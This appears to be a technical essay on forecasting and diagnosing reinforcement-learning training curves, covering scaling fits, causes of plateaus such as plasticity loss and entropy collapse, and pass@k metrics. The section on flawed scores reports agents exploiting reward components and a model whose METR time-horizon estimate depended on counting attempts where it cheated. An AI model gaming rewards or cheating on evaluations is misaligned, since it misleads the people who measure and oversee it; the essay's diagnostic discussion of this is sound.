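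The agent gained thousands of points in the first three weeks and about 330 in the next 19 days. Those 19 days nearly doubled its total practice, and 330 points is a lot for a doubling. If each doubling keeps adding the same number of points, the curve is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of practice, but it flattens steadily when plotted against days. A curve that flattens against days therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent is running out of things to learn.

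AlphaZero's curve for chess flattened more clearly. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*, trained it for 700,000 steps. It passed Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, after about 300,000 steps, and its rating rose little after that. This is probably partly because strong chess programs draw so often, which limits any rating lead. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of about 57%, which is equivalent to a lead of only about 52 rating points.

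KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), has a much longer record. Its public training run began in late 2020 on computers lent by volunteers. The project has switched to larger or better-designed networks several times, so its rating history combines the learning curves of several different agents. A long rise in such a record is good evidence that there was still more to learn about Go, but poor evidence that any one of those networks would have kept improving for as long.

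These were single runs or a handful of runs, too few to fit a general law. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) systematically studied Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board of hexagonal cells. He trained AlphaZero-style agents of many sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Hex is simple enough at these sizes that an existing program could serve as a standard of perfect play, so he knew the best possible performance.

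On each board, the best achievable rating at first stayed flat at the level of random play, then rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, then went flat again at perfect play. On the straight part, ten times as much computation added about 500 rating points, or about 150 points per doubling. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven and widened the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 points.

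With such regularities, experiments on small boards can predict the results of experiments on larger boards, which take more compute. If the factor of seven continued to hold, perfect play on an 11×11 board would take about 49 times as much compute as on a 9×9 board. But the straight part of the curve doesn't show where it will end. Jones could predict the end only because he had seen agents reach perfect play on smaller boards. Most environments come in one size, and nobody knows what perfect play in them looks like.

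### When the raw score is a bad measure

Ratings need opponents, but many environments have only one agent and a score. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) explain in *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* why fitting a curve to the average score often fails. A game's designer decides how many points each achievement earns, and those points need not match how hard the achievement is to learn. An agent may improve for a long time without scoring more, then get past an obstacle and gain many points at once. A smooth formula fitted to such a curve mostly describes the scoring system.

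They replaced the score with a measure called intrinsic performance, which is the least computation that could train an agent, of whatever size, to the same score. If an agent took 10 units of computation to train, but the best-sized network could have reached the same score with 4, its intrinsic performance is 4. Progress measured this way was smooth enough to fit with power laws in model size and amount of practice. Because intrinsic performance is expressed in units of computation, a developer can use it to choose what size of network to train, but not to forecast the score that network will reach.

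Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, calculated Elo ratings for single-player agents, with random play at zero. They ran every trained agent on the same 1,024 copies of a game and treated each copy as a match, which the agent with the higher score won. The games were Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game in which the player fights, gathers materials and explores dungeons.

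The ratings rose almost in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, by about 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. Zheng and colleagues fitted the lines to runs of between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and then tested them on larger runs:

| Game | Computation (operations) | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 |
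| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The same kind of line fitted to the raw score did much worse. In Starpilot it matched the early data but missed the later results, and in Craftax it didn't even match the early data.

The rating forecasts are good for such a long extrapolation, but both of the longest ones were about 80 points too high. An agent with the forecast rating would score about 61% against the real one. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase brought about 98 points instead of 224. Some of that shortfall may come from the settings, because at the largest scale the researchers used the configuration their formulas recommended without searching for a better one. The curve could also be starting to flatten, but two games with one data point each at that scale are not enough to tell.

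Their Craftax agents also scaled irregularly at small budgets. The larger of two networks did better with 10¹⁴ operations, the smaller did better with 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger did better again with 10¹⁵. Around the crossover, the agents were learning to enter the dungeon and to stop fighting, which was no longer necessary. Someone who compared the two sizes only at the middle budget would have picked the wrong network. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there may be no single law of this kind for arbitrary environments.

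### A curve for language models

For language models solving mathematics problems, a more convenient measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that give a correct answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how it grows. Most of their experiments used a model with eight billion parameters and a bank of about 53,000 problems. They kept 1,000 of these problems out of training and had the model try each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. The resulting curve measures improvement on new problems from the same bank, which is near transfer at most.

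They describe the pass rate $R$ after $C$ GPU-hours with this formula:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Plotted against the logarithm of $C$, this is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, climbs and levels off. It has four parameters:

- $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
- $A$ is the asymptote, the pass rate that the curve approaches as training continues.
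- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain. Setting $C = C_{\text{mid}}$ makes the denominator 2, whatever the value of $B$.
- $B$ controls the steepness. A larger $B$ means a faster climb around the midpoint and an earlier levelling-off.

Made-up but realistic numbers show what the formula implies. Let $R_0 = 0.30$, $A = 0.61$, $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 5{,}000$ GPU-hours. At 10,000 GPU-hours the denominator is $1 + 0.5$, so the pass rate is $0.30 + 0.31/1.5$, or about 0.507. Further doublings give:

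| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling | Still to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.455 | – | 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 0.507 | 0.052 | 0.103 |
| 20,000 | 0.548 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
| 40,000 | 0.576 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| 80,000 | 0.592 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

Each doubling takes twice as many GPU-hours as the one before and raises the pass rate by less. The first 5,000 extra GPU-hours add about five percentage points, while the last 40,000 add less than two. Reaching a pass rate of 0.60 would take 150,000 GPU-hours, almost twice the total in the bottom row, and would add less than one more point.

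The last column follows from rearranging the formula:

$$A - R(C) = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C/C_{\text{mid}})^B}$$

Once $C$ is well past the midpoint, doubling it divides the remaining gain by about $2^B$, which is 2 in the example. In Khatri and colleagues' larger mathematics runs, $B$ was between about 1.6 and 2.5, so those curves level off sooner than the example curve. With $B = 1.9$, each late doubling leaves about a quarter of the gain that remained before it.

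### How good was the forecast?

Khatri and colleagues' longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the sigmoid to its scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and extended the curve, and the later scores lay close to it. They left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the score climbs quickly there and doesn't yet follow the formula.

The forecast for the second half of the run was successful, but there was little improvement left to predict. With the fitted values $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} \approx 10{,}900$, the formula gives about 93% of the model's total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and about 98% by 100,000. Even if the model had started from a pass rate of zero, the second half would have added only about 0.03, so a guess that the score would stay the same would also have been close. The fitted asymptote is itself uncertain by about 0.02, which is how much it varied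 when the researchers repeated a run three times.

Their shorter tests have the same weakness. For many of the recipes they compared, they fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 8,000. The values they report for their standard recipe imply that about 90% of the gain had already occurred by then. So the evidence is good that a sigmoid can describe how a curve finishes once it has clearly begun to bend, but these experiments hardly test whether it can predict the finish from the steep part, which is much harder.

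The choice of formula still made a large difference. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it put the asymptote at 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. Dropping the data before 5,000 hours brought the power law's asymptote down to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The two formulas are nearly identical far beyond the midpoint, where the sigmoid reduces to

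$$R(C) \approx A - \frac{(A-R_0)\,C_{\text{mid}}^B}{C^B}$$

which is a power law. They part ways earlier, and a power law that has to match the early climb as well bends too gently later on. A projection that changes this much when one drops the first few points deserves little trust. Anyone with the data can run that check in minutes.

### When the formula supplies the bend

A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so a rising pass rate must eventually level off. The sigmoid has this levelling-off built in, so fitting it returns an asymptote even when the curve shows no sign of bending, and the number may be almost arbitrary. Khatri and colleagues' fitting program considered only asymptotes between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 0.90 whatever the data looked like. This hardly matters for the long training run, because the score did level off near 0.65, but it would matter for a run that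 stopped early.

In the worked example, data from a run that ends at 10,000 GPU-hours contain almost no information about when a straight-line projection will fail. The sigmoid is almost straight around its midpoint, and a straight line through that point rises by 0.054 per doubling of GPU-hours. At 2,500 and 10,000 GPU-hours, the line and the sigmoid differ by about 0.002, far less than the noise in a typical measurement. By 80,000 GPU-hours, the line gives a pass rate of 0.67 and the sigmoid gives 0.59. The line must fail eventually, because its pass rate rises above 1 between five and six million GPU-hours.

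Several groups used the straight line anyway in 2026, calling it a log-linear law. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared it with the sigmoid. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once on mathematics problems alone and once on the same problems with some programming tasks added. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much computation.

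Over the first 200 steps, both formulas fitted extremely well and were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, so the sigmoid predicted it better and the line increasingly overestimated it. The two runs used the same model and method, with a modest change in the problems. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of RL, that both formulas approximate the same learning process over a short stretch of training. A close fit to a short run is therefore no reason to prefer either formula.

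They also tested whether projections hold on tasks outside the training bank, which earlier studies had mostly left out. The forecasts for mathematics benchmarks were reliable up to about twice the computation. Those for programming and planning were much less reliable, and the curves for single benchmarks were less steady than their average. The human practice data had the same averaging problem. When a developer publishes a smooth curve for an average of ten benchmarks, the individual curves may be uneven.

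*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) studies a system that learns to prove theorems partly by inventing its own practice problems. The paper fits a sigmoid to the share of target theorems the system has proved so far. Dropping a random half of the data points changed the fitted asymptote by only 1.1%. This suggests that noise has little effect on the estimate, but it doesn't test whether a sigmoid is the right formula, because every refit assumes one. The researchers seem to agree, as they call true asymptotes unobservable and use fitted ones only to supplement long runs.

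Anyone judging a projection first needs to know the range of the data. If the curve has clearly bent, a sigmoid fitted to it is probably a fair guide to the next doubling or two. If it hasn't, giving projections from both formulas is safer, with the gap between them treated as the minimum uncertainty. A better test is to hide the later half of the data, fit both formulas to the earlier half, and see which would have predicted the rest.

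### Why the asymptote moves

Even a well-estimated asymptote applies only to one training set-up, and changing the numerical precision can shift it. In large-scale RL, one program generates the model's attempts quickly and another updates the model. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same word. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, and small errors in that ratio can spoil the training. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the last layer at higher precision in both programs.

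The mathematics problems and the model's size had not changed, so the lower figure came from a fault in the software. The size of the effect is uncertain, because both figures are long extrapolations from runs of only a few thousand GPU-hours. When Khatri and colleagues later removed the fix from their finished recipe, the eight-billion-parameter model did about as well, apparently because other changes had made the training less sensitive to the error. With a larger model, the fix helped again.

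Other choices moved the asymptote as well. These are the fitted values for some of their large mathematics runs:

| Run | Asymptote $A$ | Midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, eight billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Same, with longer attempts allowed | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Same, with more attempts per training step | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

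The second row shows how comparing methods on a small budget can mislead. According to the fitted curves, after 4,000 GPU-hours the standard run has made about 70% of its total gain and the run with longer attempts only about 12%. Most people would stop the run with longer attempts there, even though it ends higher. An early lead can come from a small $C_{\text{mid}}$, a high $A$ or both, but only the asymptote $A$ matters to someone who plans to train for a long time.

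What a model learned before RL matters even more, at least in small models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess puzzles in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on puzzles with a single best line of play, rewarding a model only if it found every move. With chess, they could control exactly what each model had seen, which is impossible with a model trained on a large part of the internet.

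Ten of their runs used models with 20 million parameters that had received different amounts of pretraining. The puzzles and the RL method were the same in all ten, and every puzzle had a correct solution, so the highest possible score was always 1. The fitted RL asymptotes ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. Models that were better at predicting human chess moves before RL had higher asymptotes, and a linear fit on that measure alone accounted for about 90% of the variation.

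Shen and colleagues could estimate asymptotes only at one very small model size, and from only ten runs. They estimated that doing the same for their larger models, which had up to 680 million parameters in these experiments, would take roughly ten times more RL computation per run, so for those they used the log-linear formula and compared slopes. Models that had seen more games before RL generally gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. They found a similar pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, so it is probably not peculiar to chess. They warn that their straight lines describe only the range they measured and should not be taken as evidence of unbounded improvement.

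A flattening RL curve may therefore be a reason to put more compute into a better base model. For the 20-million-parameter chess models, the best share of total compute to use for RL rose from about 5% when the budget was small to about 32% as the budget grew. Further practice on the puzzles was a poor use of compute when the model had little pretraining, but became more worthwhile as the model's starting knowledge improved.

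## Find out why improvement has stopped

Improvement can level off because the agent has reached the environment's ceiling, the network has become hard to train, the rewards no longer distinguish good attempts from bad ones, or the scoring is faulty. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a fitted asymptote doesn't show which one applies.

The first thing to check is whether the score has really stopped rising. A score of 50% measured on 36 tasks has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a real gain of 5 points would usually go unnoticed. With 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2 points. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of RL runs on one or a few GPUs, mentions a comparison whose ranking changed when it was based on 500 samples instead of 36.

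### The network can no longer learn

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data, and long training can reduce it. A network consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on the result. The most common type of unit in older RL agents, the ReLU, passes on zero whenever the sum is negative. While a unit's output is zero, small changes to its weights don't affect the network's output, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training doesn't change them. A unit that is inactive for almost every input may therefore stay inactive, which leaves the network with fewer working units.

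Growing weights also slow learning, as *SingularClip* (2026) explains. Many networks rescale the signals between layers, so multiplying the weights $\theta$ by a constant $c$ leaves the output $f$ unchanged. Differentiating $f(x;c\theta) = f(x;\theta)$ with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla f(x;c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla f(x;\theta)$$

Doubling the weights halves the gradient, so each step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by half as much. Since the weights are also twice as large, the relative change is only a quarter of what it was. Weights tend to grow during training, so learning can slow down even if nobody lowers the learning rate.

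An agent can lose plasticity even in an environment that never changes. As its policy improves, it reaches new situations, and the future rewards it learns to predict change too. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, reproduced this with the Atari video game Up n Down. They saved an agent's policy every 10 million frames and trained a separate network to predict how many points each saved policy would earn from then on. The network took longer and longer to learn when it kept its weights from one policy to the next, but not when it started afresh each time.

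The effect is easier to see when the task changes as well. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained Rainbow, a strong Atari agent of the time, on five games in a repeating sequence, with 20 million frames per visit. It did fairly well on its first visit to each game, but on later visits it usually learned more slowly and finished with lower scores, and in some games it eventually stopped improving. Forgetting would explain why it had to relearn a game, but not why it did so less well than the first time. In the game Alien, fewer units were active with each visit and the gradients shrank, although the prediction errors remained large.

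Changing the task does not always cause this damage. Abbas and colleagues trained an agent on one game at a time, switching between that game's modes. The agent clearly lost plasticity in Breakout, but in Freeway it recovered faster when it returned to a mode and beat its earlier scores.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, avoided the complications of RL by training a network on 2,000 image tasks in a row, each to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about what a simple linear network achieves. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, gives new random weights to a small fraction of the least useful units after every training example, and it appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) found something similar in simulated walking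 robots. With Adam, a standard training algorithm, the share of inactive units rose faster after 200 to 300 million steps, just as the robots' scores began to fall. With continual backpropagation, the share stayed nearly flat.

More drastic resets can make the agent perform worse. *AltNet* (2025) points out that when a method resets a whole network, the untrained network may then control the agent. Ordinary regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, is a sensible first step. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 50 remedies in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that such general techniques often work better than methods designed specifically to preserve plasticity.

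Nikishin and colleagues also provide a test. They freeze the final layers of the agent's network, $h_\theta$, and add two identical copies with fresh random weights, $\theta'_1$ and $\theta'_2$. The output becomes

$$h_\theta(x) + h_{\theta'_1}(x) - h_{\theta'_2}(x)$$

The copies cancel at first, so the agent behaves exactly as before. Training then updates only $\theta'_1$, so the agent has fresh weights to learn with but no more trainable weights than before. If it improves faster than an untreated copy of the agent, lost plasticity is the likely reason it had stopped improving.

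This "plasticity injection" doubled the agent's final score in Phoenix but made no difference in Assault, though the agent had stopped improving in both games. At around 2,800 points, Assault starts to require an action that was useless until then, and the agent had not discovered it. The two plateaus therefore had different causes, which nobody could have identified from the learning curves alone. There were only three runs per game, and Nikishin and colleagues call lost plasticity their best interpretation of the improvements, since nobody can measure plasticity directly.

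In some difficult environments, unstable estimates of future reward are a bigger problem than lost plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to simulated control tasks. In the hardest and noisiest ones, agents failed mainly because these estimates became unstable.

### Lost plasticity in language models

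Most of this evidence comes from small networks, many of them playing old video games. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn. After every cycle they trained a temporary copy on Vietnamese, which the model had never seen, and measured how efficiently it learned. All the models eventually became worse at this, the smaller ones sooner. The number of training blocks before the decline began was roughly

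$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and each block contains five billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For a model with a billion parameters, the unrounded formula gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation to three times the size of the largest model tested, and the declines were small. But they also appeared in the three models that trained on all the languages mixed together, so a sudden change of task is not necessary.

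The usual warning signs were unreliable. The 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse at learning Vietnamese even after its share of inactive units stopped rising. For a language model, training a copy on something new and measuring how fast it learns is a better test than counting inactive units.

This experiment concerned pretraining, but two others come closer to RL. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to imitate worked solutions to mathematics problems, a common preparation for RL. They trained one version for two passes through the solutions and another for 32. Before RL, the 32-pass version scored slightly higher on a standard mathematics test, 15.8% against 15.2%, but it gained much less from RL. Its weights moved less even though its gradients were larger. Moving the weights part of the way back towards the base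 model and resetting the most overconfident units restored much of the benefit of RL.

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical small language models in a two-turn game. Both models in a pair received the same rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its answers. In every pair, that model later learned a new task faster. RL can therefore affect how well a language model learns afterwards, and Schulz notes that an ordinary evaluation may not reveal the difference.

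Neither experiment shows that a long RL run in one environment makes a large language model lose its ability to learn. This loss of plasticity could explain a plateau in such a run, but it is much better established for Atari agents.

### Learning one part damages another

A network uses the same weights for every part of an environment, so an update that helps in one place can do harm elsewhere. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, express this for a language model. Suppose training uses the attempt $y$ at problem $x$, and let $y'$ be a correct solution to another problem, $x'$. After one small step, the log-probability of that other solution changes by about

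$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $A$ is positive if the step makes attempt $y$ more likely. The dot product is positive if the same changes to the weights favour both solutions, and negative if changes that favour one work against the other. For example, if a model has two weights and the gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$, the dot product is $-0.5$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $A = 1$, the step raises the first log-probability by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.05.

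Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* that such interference can hold an agent back within a single game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a series of rooms, their Rainbow agent (with an added bonus for exploring) got stuck at 6,600 points. They then trained a copy of it separately, starting the copy's games where the original had got stuck. The copy reliably got further, with a best score of 14,500. Because the two agents had separate weights, the copy could learn the later rooms without damaging the original's play in the earlier ones.

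The original agent had already seen some of the game beyond the sticking point, so a complete failure to explore does not explain why it stopped improving. Across the Atari games, the same procedure raised the score of an ordinary Rainbow agent by a median of 25%. Training the original agent for twice as long raised the score by only 3.3%, and doubling the network's capacity raised it by 7.4%. Some of the copy's advantage may still come from practising only the later part of the game, which an agent that starts from the beginning rarely reaches.

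Interference depends on the game. In Pong, learning at one stage usually improved the agent's predictions at the others, but in Montezuma's Revenge, learning at any of the stages Fedus and colleagues examined worsened its predictions at all the others.

Nguyen and colleagues found interference in RL on language models, using about 40,000 mathematics problems and models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. During training, the average score on four test sets rose, but the models became less likely to produce correct solutions that the base model had found. A model can lose one solution and still learn to solve the problem another way, but after about 300 steps, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts also fell below the base model's. Training had strengthened the solutions that were already likely at the expense of others.

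Unlike in the Montezuma's Revenge plateau, the model's average score rises here while the range of problems it can solve narrows. Developers can detect this narrowing by tracking results for each problem separately. Nguyen and colleagues reduced it by training the model only on problems it was unlikely to solve and penalising the model for losing solutions it already had.

### The network is too small or too shallow

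Sometimes an agent stops improving because its network cannot represent better behaviour. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach targets, using networks with up to 1,024 layers instead of the usual two to five. In the deepest runs, the networks that evaluated actions had 1,024 layers, but the network that chose actions had 512 because training was unstable at the full depth.

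Deeper networks produced different behaviour as well as higher scores. A humanoid robot with a four-layer network fell over or threw itself towards the target, while one with 16 layers walked upright. In a maze blocked by a wall, a robot with a 64-layer network struggled and fell, but one with 256 layers learned to fold forward and lever itself over the wall. Improvement often came in jumps, at depths that differed from task to task, so a network may still be too small even if making it slightly larger brings no gain.

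On the humanoid tasks, the gain over a four-layer network was more than fiftyfold. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near the target, so the four-layer network must have scored below 20.

A bigger network might do better because it learns more from the same experience or because it explores more and so collects better experience. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect experience and trained a deep and a shallow network on it. The deep network learned much more than the shallow one when the collecting agent was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. The extra capacity therefore helped only when the experience was good enough to learn from.

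The training method mattered too. The study used contrastive RL, which trains the agent to recognise which actions lead towards which later situations, so the agent still learns from an attempt that misses its target. Several standard methods based on predicting future reward gained nothing from more than four layers, and some got worse.

The robot experiments are weak evidence about language models, which already have many layers. Khatri and colleagues' larger model had a higher fitted asymptote than their smaller one, but the two also differed in design and pretraining.

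### The rewards no longer distinguish between attempts

With GRPO, the method used in the web shop, training can stop because every attempt at a problem earns the same reward. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at one problem and receives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

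The advantage takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient, so attempts below the group's average become less likely.

Suppose the model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times, earning a reward of 1 for its only correct attempt and 0 for the others. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about 3.87 and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.26. One success is therefore enough to push the model clearly toward the correct attempt. But if all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes no gradient.

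If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all 16 get the same reward is $p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$:

| Success rate per attempt | Share of problems with no gradient |
|---|---|
| 99% | 85% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

At a 99% success rate, all 16 attempts succeed on about 85% of problems, which does little harm because the model has little left to learn. At 1%, all 16 attempts fail on the same share of problems, although the model still has nearly everything to learn. The average score can hide this. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on half of its problems and 1% of the time on the other half averages 50%, which looks ideal for learning, but it learns nothing from about 85% of the problems.

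Developers can test for this by counting the groups in which all rewards are equal, with separate counts for all-success and all-failure groups. They can replace the problems that the model always solves and make more attempts at those it always fails. At a 1% success rate, making 64 attempts instead of 16 reduces the share of all-failure groups from 85% to 53%, but requires four times as much sampling. Developers can also give partial credit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that a reward for complete success alone could not teach a behaviour that the base model almost never produced, whereas a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward could.

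### The agent has stopped trying alternatives

The attempts in a group can also earn equal rewards because they are nearly identical. Entropy measures the variety in a policy's choices. For a choice between options $a$ with probabilities $\pi(a)$, it is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln \pi(a)$$

Two equally likely options give an entropy of 0.69, but if one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.06. RL normally lowers entropy because it makes successful behaviour more likely. This becomes a problem if the agent settles on one approach before it has found a better one. Researchers call this entropy collapse and have observed it directly in RL on language models.

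*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two strengths, 0.001 and 0.005, of a term added to the training objective to favour varied choices. The stronger setting did more to prevent the collapse, and the model also scored better on test problems. Making the model choose unlikely words more often during practice is a weaker remedy, which only delayed the collapse in *Scaling Up RL* (2025).

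A model's outputs may lose their variety before RL begins. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model that had imitated the solutions 32 times had an average entropy of 0.024 per token, compared with 0.184 for the model that had imitated them twice, so RL had fewer alternatives to choose from. The heavily trained model scored slightly higher with a single attempt, but allowing several attempts raised its score by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for the other model.

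More entropy is not always better. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that random rewards on a broad range of tasks raised a model's entropy and badly damaged its abilities. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained agents to do research with text and images, treats falling entropy as a collapse only if the fall continues while the reward stays flat, to avoid forcing variety on an agent that is still improving. After a collapse, the developers return to the last version saved before it and resume training with a stronger entropy term and a lower learning rate.

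### The score is wrong

A flawed score can make an agent seem to have stopped improving when it hasn't. If the grader rejects correct answers because of their format, the agent may improve without its score rising. Verma therefore lists the answer-extraction program among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero.

A score that rises for the wrong reason is harder to notice. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. One can check for this by comparing the reward with a measure that isn't used in training and reading a sample of the highest-scoring attempts. If the reward combines several things, such as correctness and good use of tools, plotting each separately can show which one the agent is exploiting. Verma's remedy is to make the other rewards depend on a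 correct answer.

Cheating can distort an evaluation as badly as it distorts training. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. A developer who changed the counting rule between two versions of a model could report a large gain, or none, regardless of how the model's ability had changed.

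With a language model, it makes sense to check the scoring and the training logs before doing extra training runs, because checking them takes little time or compute. The table follows that order.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward and an independent measure disagree | Flawed score | Read a sample of attempts and grade them again | Correct the grader and measure again |
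| Most groups of attempts earn identical rewards | Vanished signal | Count all-success and all-failure groups separately | Replace solved problems; use partial credit or more attempts on hard ones |
| Entropy keeps falling while the reward stays flat | Entropy collapse | Plot entropy and reward together | Return to an earlier version; strengthen the entropy term and lower the learning rate |
| The agent gets stuck at one point, or gains on some tasks bring losses on others | Interference | Train a separate copy from the sticking point; track each task | Use separate networks, or penalise the loss of earlier solutions |
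| Errors stay large but learning gets slower | Lost plasticity | Inject fresh weights, or train a copy on something new | Regularise; reset little-used units |
| Different runs with the same network stop at a similar level | Too little capacity | Train a larger network on the same experience | Use a deeper or larger network, if the training method benefits from it |

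## Test whether training adds ability or only reliability

A score can rise because a model solves problems it could never solve before, or because it now solves nearly every time the problems it used to solve once in fifty attempts. Both help users, but they lead to different forecasts. If training only makes existing solutions more reliable, improvement will stop once the model dependably solves the problems its base model solved occasionally. The average score can be the same in both cases, so researchers distinguish them by having the model attempt each problem many times.

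### Counting successes over many attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem that a model solves in 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2%. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is $0.98^{256}$, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256 is about 99%. At a large $k$, a problem the model rarely solves therefore scores almost as high as one it solves reliably. A problem the model cannot solve has a pass@k of zero, however large $k$ is.

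Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while the average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. The model is now far more useful to someone who needs an answer on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers make $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. Putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ in the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard estimator instead takes all the possible sets of $k$ attempts from the batch and calculates what share of them contain at least one success:

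$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

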